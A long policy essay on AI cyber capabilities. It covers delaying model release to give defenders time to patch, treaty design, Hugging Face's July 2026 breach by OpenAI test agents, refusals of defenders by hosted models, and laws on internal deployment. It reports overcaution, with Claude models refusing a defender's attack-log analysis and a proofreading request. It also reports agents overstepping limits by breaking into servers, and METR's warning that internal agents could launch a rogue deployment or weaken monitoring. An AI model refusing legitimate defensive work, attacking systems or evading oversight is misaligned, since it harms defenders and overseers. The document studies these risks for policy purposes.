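| After 4 months | Exposed for 1 month | 5 months to spare |
| Only with the open-weight release | Exposed for 3 months | Exposed for 3 months |

Keeping the weights secret for another six months would protect the organisation in the last row from attack during those months, but leave it just as unprepared at the end unless it used the time to, for example, scan its code with weaker models or install patches that others have written. So the number of defenders who get access matters as much as the length of the delay.

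The real lag depends on whether one measures to the first comparable model from any developer or to the first with open weights. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That is 8 to 14 months after Mythos Preview first appeared. But the forecast covers any developer, including those that keep their weights closed and add safeguards. An open-weight release could come later, or as early as December 2026 if one of those companies chose to publish its weights.

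Other estimates compare open-weight and closed models on the same tests and count the months it takes the open-weight models to reach the same scores. These are better evidence than a developer's expectation, but the result depends on the tests. An open-weight model might match Mythos at general programming well before it could combine four flaws to take over a server. It might also score well because it was trained heavily on similar problems, and do worse on real software. The length of the buffer depends on when attackers can exploit the programs that organisations actually run.

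If Anthropic's range is right and patching takes three months, the latest an organisation could safely start was between September 2026 and March 2027. Partners admitted in April or June had enough time even at the early end of that range. An organisation that started in September, when ENISA got its model, would have finished in December, about when the earliest rivals were due.

### Whether defenders can make use of the time

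The calculation assumes that an organisation can finish patching, which critics of a short buffer doubt. An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to close all of them. Suppose a hospital has 100 serious flaws and fixes 95 during the delay. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of finding each of the other five, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. Fixing 99 would reduce that chance to 30 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from fixing the last few flaws, which are likely to be the hardest to find or fix.

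Many systems never get a patch. The maker of an old hospital scanner may have closed, or the hospital may be unable to spare the machine for a day. Publishing a patch can make things worse for those who don't install it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A capable model makes that comparison easy. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three computer security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who find flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

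Defenders have advantages too. They can read and change their own code, which outsiders often cannot see. A large software company can fix a flaw once and send the patch to millions of machines. Attackers also often need more than one flaw, because a well-built system has several barriers. If the attacker of the hospital needed two of the five remaining flaws, the chance of success would fall from 83 to 47 per cent. Defenders can add barriers, such as a second login step or a separate network for medical machines, without first finding a flaw.

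Defenders should have a clearer advantage with new software, because a developer can have a model check the code before anyone uses it. The danger is greatest during the transition, when models have found many old flaws and people have fixed few of them, as Anthropic also warned in its May update.

This supports a delay of more than six months. So does the fact that a developer cannot take back weights it published too early, but can still release a model it has withheld for too long. Toner would reply that developers rarely have that much freedom to choose. Anthropic could keep Mythos private for years, but its rivals would still catch up.

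### If a treaty made withholding a duty

A treaty could change that by requiring every developer to withhold any model with Mythos's abilities for a fixed period. In the first table row above, the developer's restraint gained the partner three months because an open-weight rival arrived after six months. If the rival also had to wait a year, the partner would gain far more time, and the developer would not lose customers to a less careful competitor. This is the strongest reason to require withholding by agreement instead of leaving it to companies.

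The duty would need an end date, because the falling costs that Toner describes would make a permanent duty hard to maintain. An end date would also give software companies a deadline for fixing old flaws. If they believed that nobody would ever release such a model, they would have less reason to fix those flaws and would be unprepared if someone stole the weights even once.

Somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender. In 2026 Anthropic made that decision, and the US government then objected to one list of defenders and approved another. Defenders are hard to identify on technical grounds because they use the same skills as attackers. Security companies break into their clients' networks, with permission, to test their security. Many governments protect their own networks and spy on others, sometimes through the same agency. If each party to a treaty could nominate its own defenders,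 the United States would have to expect a Chinese nominee to pass useful software flaws to Chinese intelligence, and China would expect the same of an American nominee.

Which country's law governs access matters as much as who decides on it. The June order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The diffusion rule of 2025 had left people abroad free to use American models over the internet, but this order treated such use as an export. American export law also treats a foreigner's use of controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so a German engineer at an American power company would have lost access while an American colleague could legally have kept it. If a treaty left decisions about access to each developer's home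 country, American law would determine who could defend themselves with American models, Chinese law would determine who could use Chinese ones for defence, and countries with no frontier developer would depend on both.

Most of this depends on the terms of the agreement. Regulating release unavoidably keeps a model from some people who would use it well, since nobody can vet hundreds of thousands of organisations in a few months. But it does not require a nationality test, which cut off engineers regardless of what they protected. Drafters could instead rank applicants by how many people depend on their systems, reserve places for each party's hospitals and utilities, and admit all of them on the same day. An independent body could hear appeals. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body, with public and private members, might be the best place for this kind of work in the medium term.

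For everyone else, the treaty could require developers to offer patches through a service like Claude Security, open to customers in every member state. This would avoid most arguments over who is trustworthy, although governments would still worry about sending their code to a company in a rival country. A maker of hospital software in Shanghai might refuse to submit its code to an American model, and Chinese law might forbid it to do so. The company could use a Chinese model if one were good enough, which is one reason China might want the same duty to apply to its own developers.

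Governments would almost certainly insist on a right to suspend access in an emergency. Without limits, that right would allow a repeat of the events of June. A suspension could lapse after two weeks unless the government gave the other parties its reasons, and it could exempt defenders already at work unless they were the source of the danger. American officials investigating a jailbreak would have to accept that a foreign hospital might keep using an American model in the meantime.

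## Hugging Face's search for a model to analyse an attack

Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before anyone exploited them. A company that is already under attack may need a capable model within hours, and has to show it the attacker's code. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its servers and stole internal data and credentials.

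In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), technology consultant Brian Williamson writes that Hugging Face asked a commercial frontier model for help with the incident, was blocked by its safeguards, and turned to a Chinese open-weight model that "succeeded in defusing the danger". He concludes that governments should embrace open models. Hugging Face's own account confirms the refusal but describes a smaller role for the Chinese model.

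### What Hugging Face asked the models to do

Hugging Face noticed the break-in with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The security team then had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They wanted AI agents to read it and work out the order of events, which credentials the attacker had touched, what traces to search for on other machines, and which actions were decoys.

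The team first sent this material, which included real attack commands, exploit code and files the attacker had used to control compromised machines, to frontier models over the internet. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The disclosure does not name the models, but a longer report of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), so they seem to have done some of it. The incident provides no evidence of how OpenAI's or Google's models would have responded.

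The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), on its own servers. Hugging Face says analysing the log with AI took hours rather than the usual days. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, it also did not have to send the credentials in the log to another company.

The disclosure doesn't say how much time the refusals took up. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the team "quickly switched" and that the hosted models were also slower and more expensive. Hugging Face published the disclosure on a Thursday and had detected the intrusion that same week, so the failed attempt can have taken a few days at most, and probably took hours.

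Jernite also said that GLM-5.2 helped the company contain the attack very quickly. The disclosure credits the model only with analysis and lists the containment work separately, including closing the flaw, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* places the model's work after the security team had contained the intrusion. But OpenAI (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun containment and reconstruction when the two companies' teams connected. Analysis and containment probably overlapped, with the analysis showing people which machines and credentials to deal with. That help was valuable, but calling it "defusing the danger" overstates it.

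### Why the safeguards stopped a defender

A safeguard works from the text of a request, usually with little information about who sent it. To find out what an exploit did, a defender asks a model to take the code apart and explain how it gains control of a machine. An attacker who wants to reuse the code could send the same request. Anthropic's safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one", according to Hugging Face's longer report, quoted in PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*.

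Providers have reason to doubt users who claim to be defenders. In recent break-ins, attackers got help from AI models by pretending to do defensive work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. If a provider accepted every such claim, attackers could get past the safeguard by lying.

The log of an attack is especially likely to trigger a safeguard. If 1 per cent of the events in Hugging Face's log looked dangerous enough to block, and the team sent the log in batches of 100 events, only about 37 per cent of the batches (0.99^100) would get through. Sending events one at a time would get 99 per cent of them through, but the 170 missing events would probably include the ones that showed how the attacker got in.

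The customer of a hosted model cannot change any of this, because the provider holds the weights and sets the rules. The provider can also suspend the account of a customer who keeps sending exploit code. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a company in the middle of an incident cannot have its tools refusing work or "getting your account flagged" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). OpenAI was able to reduce its models' refusals for the test that led to the break-in because it held their weights. Hugging Face got similar freedom by downloading GLM-5.2.

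Some refusals had little to do with security work. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the incident and instead passed him to a weaker model (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

### Whether vetted access would have helped

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give vetted security teams access to models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, was running before the attack, but Hugging Face joined only afterwards.

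OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July but did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The next day, OpenAI announced that it had given Hugging Face access. Ordinary applicants should not expect a decision that fast, because OpenAI had an obvious reason to help a company its agents had attacked. In the announcement, OpenAI invited other defenders to apply but did not say how long they would wait. Access came too late for Hugging Face's first analysis of the log, although it could still help the company find other weaknesses.

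Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, according to PromptArmor, which sells tools for managing AI security risks. PromptArmor also says that security teams still report blocked requests on models with relaxed safeguards. If Hugging Face had enrolled in advance, Opus might have done more of the work, but Fable would probably still have refused.

Another condition of using Fable 5 was that Anthropic keeps records of conversations with the model, which its staff may review. Many companies could not accept this for a log that contains working credentials and customers' data. They could remove the credentials first, but this takes time and can hide which ones the attacker used.

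Vetted access is therefore most useful to a team that enrols before an attack and tests the model on realistic material. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume their tools will work on an attacker's real files. A hospital's security team could, for example, submit the code from an old break-in and see what the model refuses. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check in advance a capable model they can run themselves. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

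Providers could also refuse fewer kinds of work. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote after the incident that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do "without issue". This is a good argument for letting models read attack logs, but a weaker one for letting them write exploits, because the best closed models may be far ahead at writing them. ExploitGym, a test published in May, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Willison reports that Mythos Preview completed 157 of its 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 120 and GPT-5.4 completed 54, while every other model tested completed fewer than 15. GLM-5.2 came out after the test, so these results do not show how well it writes exploits.

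A safeguard that allowed analysis but blocked the writing of new exploits would have let Hugging Face do most of its work. The two overlap, since a good explanation of an exploit also helps someone repeat it. But an attacker usually understands their own code already, while a defender is seeing it for the first time, so explanations should help defenders more.

### How much one incident can prove

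Hugging Face is an unusual victim because running AI models is part of its business. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 753 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a standard server with eight H100s. Two such servers would be enough, and their chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Storing each parameter in half a byte would let the model fit on one server, with some loss of quality. A district hospital is unlikely to have the server or anyone to run it, though it could hire a security company that has both.

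Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack, so there is reason for caution about his policy conclusions. But the reported refusals are easy to believe because they match Fable 5's known safeguards and Willison's experience.

Open weights also help attackers. A provider can close an attacker's account, but nobody can cut off access to a model the attacker has downloaded, and Willison notes that users can probably remove its restrictions by further training. One public success for a defender is little evidence of whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Defenders have reasons to publish what worked, while attackers rarely explain which model they used, so the public record will tend to show more of the benefits of open weights than of the harm.

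Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. That disadvantage depends largely on whether attackers keep their access. When one company's model refuses, an attacker can switch to another. An agreement that withheld comparable models everywhere would stop many attackers from doing this, but not a government or developer that already had the weights. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the July attack, because it came from OpenAI's closed models.

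The refusals came from safeguards that Anthropic wrote itself, not from a treaty, but the June shutdown of Fable 5 had given it reason to make them strict. Willison thinks the threat of further export controls has strongly influenced how restrictive frontier models are. That is plausible, since a provider that risks a shutdown for helping an attacker but faces no penalty for refusing defenders will refuse too often. A treaty that penalised only harmful answers would create the same incentive. Drafters could counter it by requiring providers to report how often they wrongly refuse vetted defenders and by limiting such refusals.

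### What a restriction on open weights would have changed

The restriction's effect would have depended largely on whom it bound. American politicians were discussing several kinds of restriction that summer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI, and Mint reported that some lawmakers wanted tighter restrictions on Chinese models.

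A US law that only stopped American developers from publishing weights would have changed nothing for Hugging Face, because GLM-5.2 is Chinese. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would have harmed defence the most, because Hugging Face, an American company, would have had to obey it, while a criminal could have ignored it and downloaded GLM-5.2.

A worldwide ban on advanced open-weight models, as in the AI 2040 proposal, would have kept GLM-5.2 from both attackers and defenders. Zhipu had released the model only about a month before the attack, and without it Hugging Face would have had to use an older open-weight model. GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5.1, scored 63.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 81 for GLM-5.2, according to Zhipu's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*.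 The older model's work would probably have needed more checking, but using it might still have been faster than reading 17,000 events by hand.

At worst, Hugging Face would have needed days instead of hours to learn what the attacker had done. It could have limited the harm by replacing every credential the attacker might have accessed, and it began a broader replacement as a precaution. A victim of ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, might suffer much more from the same delay.

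The harm from a permanent ban would also grow over time. After five years, the best model that defenders could run on their own servers would be five years old, while a hostile government could use a new one. A fixed delay before publication, as in an adaptation buffer, would also have left Hugging Face without GLM-5.2 in July, but it would keep the gap from growing indefinitely.

An agreement could make up for part of the loss by requiring providers to offer an emergency service. Hospitals, utilities and software companies would register in advance, and a registered organisation that reported an attack would get access within an hour to a model that analyses exploits. The provider would check the claim afterwards, then delete its copy of the data. This would deal with wrongful refusals, which come from the terms of access. It would not help organisations that cannot let their data leave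 their own servers, which is a drawback of any rule that withholds weights.

Giving such organisations the restricted weights would be risky just when they need them. In July, Hugging Face would have had to store a secret model on a network that an attacker had just entered. GLM-5.2 did not carry this risk, because anyone could already download it.

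## Duties that begin at release, and models used only inside companies

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test OpenAI was running on its own models. No customer took part, so a rule about who may use a released model would not have prevented it. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law on frontier AI since 2024. Many of the duties in all three laws begin at release, but each law also covers some internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own unreleased models.

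### Why rules on misuse start at release

A criminal who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can get it only after the developer sells access or publishes the weights, unless someone steals the weights or an employee turns to crime. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace AI regulation's focus on release to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the danger comes from outside users.

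A company can begin to lose control of a model that no outsider uses. Companies often give their own staff "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. These versions may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other models, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. A model that pursued goals of its own could use this access to weaken the company's monitoring or interfere with the training of its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

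The best outside evidence on this risk comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against the companies' countermeasures, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

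### When a model is on the market in Europe

The EU AI Act imposes duties on a company that places a general-purpose model "on the market". The strictest duties apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. For such a model, the company must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

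It is unclear whether a model that only its developer uses can be on the market. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles and help courts interpret them, support both readings. Recital 97 exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union".

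The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" fairly broadly in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its examples include internal use of a model that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules on general-purpose models. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

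Research is the hardest case. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo (2025) thinks this exemption is narrow and, in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, borrows a test from EU chemicals law. That law treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while work to improve a factory's production counts as product development. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that helps to build the company's next product.

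This reading is sensible, but a company could argue that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act is therefore least certain to cover the use of a model to help develop its successor, which is the internal use that matters most for loss of control.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties on internal use apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

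California requires a developer to publish a report on a new model before deploying it, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company never triggers this report. Large developers must also publish a general framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades their oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

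New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The amendments added California's quarterly summaries of internal risks, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Earlier drafts required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final law does neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

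New York goes further than California in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and must renew the registration every two years. California has no register, so officials have to work out which companies the law covers. New York's register and the two states' reports would not give officials a list of the models a company runs internally.

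### One model that no customer ever uses

Suppose a Californian company with offices in Paris and New York trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Staff in all three places use it to write code for the company's existing products and to run experiments for the next model. The company earns several billion dollars a year from older models and never sells this one. The table lists the company's duties, assuming New York's law has taken effect.

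| Event | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, if it is bound for the market | Publish a risk framework that covers internal use | Register with the state and publish a similar framework |
| Staff start to rely on the model | All duties for advanced models, if this use puts the model on the market | Review the risk assessments, if the use is "extensive" | Same as California |
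| Every three months | No fixed report, but continuous risk assessment if the Act applies | Send a confidential summary of internal risks | Same as California |
| Serious safety incident | Report without undue delay, if the Act applies | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Release | Never happens | Never happens, so no public report on the model | Same as California |

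In Europe, the Act may cover only one of the company's two uses of the model. If its engineers could not keep the existing products running without the model, that use is probably essential to a service for customers, and the Act would apply. If the model only ran experiments for a successor, the company could argue that this was research. It would have a strong reason to, because a provider must publish a summary of the training data for every model it places on the market, and the summary would reveal that the secret model exists.

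The company could also avoid using the model in Paris. The Act covers systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output, so sending the model's research results to French staff might still bring the model under the Act. If the model and its results stayed in California, European regulators would probably have no authority over it.

The two American laws clearly apply, but only the company knows when some of their duties begin. Neither law defines "extensive" use. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. It could assess the model in January, then train it further on its own code every day until March and treat each change as too small to report. Officials would receive a summary in the spring, but they wouldn't see the test results behind it or have an independent way to check it.

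The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing would not count as a large developer, however capable its internal model. It would still have to report safety incidents, but it would not have to submit a quarterly summary in either state. This suits a law about misuse, since a company without customers has nobody to misuse its model, but it is poorly suited to a law about loss of control.

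### How far ahead the internal models were

The documented cases show that internal use before release is normal. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. Pistillo's commentary, updated in 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models the companies also appear to have used before release. Anthropic reported that staff use of early versions of Opus 4.6 became more widespread while the model was still in training.

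Pistillo also quotes METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, a company with a two-month lead would have models that can handle tasks about 40 per cent longer than public models can. With a six-month lead, the tasks would be nearly three times as long. If progress sped up, the same lead in months would mean a larger difference in capability.

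Some models remained restricted after the public knew about them. Giving Mythos Preview to Anthropic's Glasswing partners apparently already counted as deployment under California's definition, because third parties had the model. The public waited another nine weeks for Claude Fable 5. A "withheld" model can therefore be one that a few hundred outsiders use every day, which is quite different from a model that only its developer knows exists.

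The companies disclosed most of this themselves, usually in the safety documents they published with a new model. Outsiders therefore learned about the internal-only use as it was ending. A company that never released a model would have no such occasion to disclose its internal use.

METR saw much more than the public did, but only on terms the companies accepted. Until a company approved the release of its private information, it could withdraw without public notice, and it could also redact that information. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. A report written this way is unlikely to exaggerate the companies' problems, which makes its warning somewhat more credible. But the public cannot tell what a less cooperative company would have hidden.

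### What outsiders cannot check

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, made internal use a subject of policy debate with its report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025). Stix and Pistillo expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally first, and found that this use appeared to be ungoverned. They worry about systems that secretly pursue their own goals, and that ungoverned internal use would weaken society's resilience and preparedness.

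Toner's adaptation buffer illustrates the second worry. A hospital cannot use the time before a capability spreads to prepare if it does not know the capability exists. Suppose that in January a model learns to find flaws in medical software, the developer announces this in July, and rivals match it in December. The hospital then has five months to prepare instead of eleven.

Secrecy also means that fewer people can look for a model's faults. After a release, users complain, academics run tests, journalists investigate and competitors look for weaknesses, whether or not the developer wants them to. When a model is used only inside a company, finding faults falls to employees, who may own shares in the company and want the next model finished. California legally protects some employees who report a danger, but only those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an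 engineer who noticed a model tampering with a training run might not qualify.

Keeping a model internal also weakens outside checks on power. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research can pull further ahead of rivals working with older public models. Customers and governments would see the result only when the company released its next product.

### Whether legal duties lengthened the gap

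Kwon and Casper suggest that laws whose duties begin at release could even make the problem worse, by giving companies a reason to keep models in-house. They argue that companies will arrange their work to protect a competitive advantage, and that these laws leave companies the most freedom when they use models internally. They offer no measurements, and the figures from 2023 and 2026 do not show such an effect.

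The six months that OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal came before any of the three laws. METR made its two-month estimate when California's law was a few weeks old and the EU could not yet fine model developers. If anything, the lead was shorter after the first duties began, but one model from 2023 cannot be compared directly with an average for 2026.

Companies also have other reasons to delay a release. They need time to test a model and build safeguards, and may lack the chips to serve millions of customers. A secret model is also harder for competitors to imitate. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although no law required it to. To isolate the effect of legal duties, a researcher would need to compare how long each company waited between its staff first using a model and releasing it, before and after a law took effect. None of the three laws requires companies to publish the date when staff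 first used a model.

Companies' incentives suggest that the present laws have little effect. If a new model would earn $10 billion a year, each day of delay would cost about $27 million. A company is unlikely to give that up to avoid writing a report, especially when California and New York require reports on internal risks anyway. It might delay if publication would expose something embarrassing or help a competitor, but only if it valued the secret very highly.

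Direct government intervention more clearly kept capable models from most users for longer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department's export order took Fable 5 away from the public for 18 days, and OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at officials' informal request. These measures provide little evidence of whether a duty to publish safety reports would have the same effect.

A treaty that made developers withhold dangerous models for a fixed period would be much closer to those interventions. If it delayed release by a year but did not restrict internal use, a developer would have a year's lead over the public by law. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the developer's staff could be using models that handle tasks eight times as long as public models can. The delay would give defenders time to patch their software, but it would also give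 the developer a year to use the model for its own research with few outsiders watching.

### Why release still makes a good trigger

Defenders of release rules can say that officials know when a release happens, whereas internal use often has no clear starting point. Ten researchers might try a model one week, a hundred programmers might be using it a month later, and by summer the company might depend on it. Regulating from the first test would burden thousands of harmless experiments, but waiting until the company depends on the model might miss most of the risky period.

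A broad rule could also hinder safety research. Scientists who train a model to deceive them, to learn how to detect deception, should not have to file the paperwork required for a commercial product. The rule could expose trade secrets too, because companies would send the government detailed reports that a spy or a careless official could leak.

Under European law, a duty linked to release can apply before the release happens. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its first large training run, and expects a company to notify it before training ends if the model is likely to pass the threshold. A developer that plans to sell a model therefore has to manage its risks while staff are still testing it. Since most frontier models so far have reached customers within months, this covers much of the internal use to date. The approach works less well for a model that the company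 intends to keep in-house, or says it has not decided whether to sell.

### Ways to report or limit internal use

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on how a company uses a model instead of what the company calls the work. A model would be covered if the company relied on it for important tasks, gave it access to sensitive systems or ran it with reduced safeguards. This would include the imagined Californian model, but officials would depend on the company to report that use honestly.

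Another option is to apply the rules only after a company has used a set amount of computation to run a model. Inspectors could check this more easily, but the limit might miss the riskiest work. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and the model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, or piece of a word, that it processes. If 3,000 employees each use 10 million tokens a day, the company reaches the limit in about five and a half months. A team of 20 using the model at the same rate to design its successor would take about 68 years to reach it.

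An agreement could combine the two approaches, with the computation limit as a backstop and a separate rule for any model that takes part in training another. Companies could keep logs of what such models do, and inspectors could examine a sample. The quarterly summaries would be more useful if they included the underlying test results. New York could restore the whistleblower protections it dropped, since employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken the rules.

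METR proposes that outsiders assess each company periodically, whether or not it is about to release anything. In its pilot, four competitors gave the same assessor access to their internal models. A law or treaty could make these assessments compulsory, so that companies couldn't quietly withdraw. It could also require a public statement of how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one, without requiring the full results to be published.

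One penalty Kwon and Casper list is to forbid a company to release models until it complies with the rules on internal use. The company would lose revenue, but it could keep using the model internally, and the gap between its internal and released models would grow. An order to stop the internal use would avoid that.

A treaty that delays release could let the developer use the model during the delay for safety tests and for finding software flaws, but not for building a more capable model. Inspectors would have trouble distinguishing these uses by power readings alone, so they would also need the company's logs and access to its staff. A developer would probably accept such a limit only if its competitors had to follow it too.
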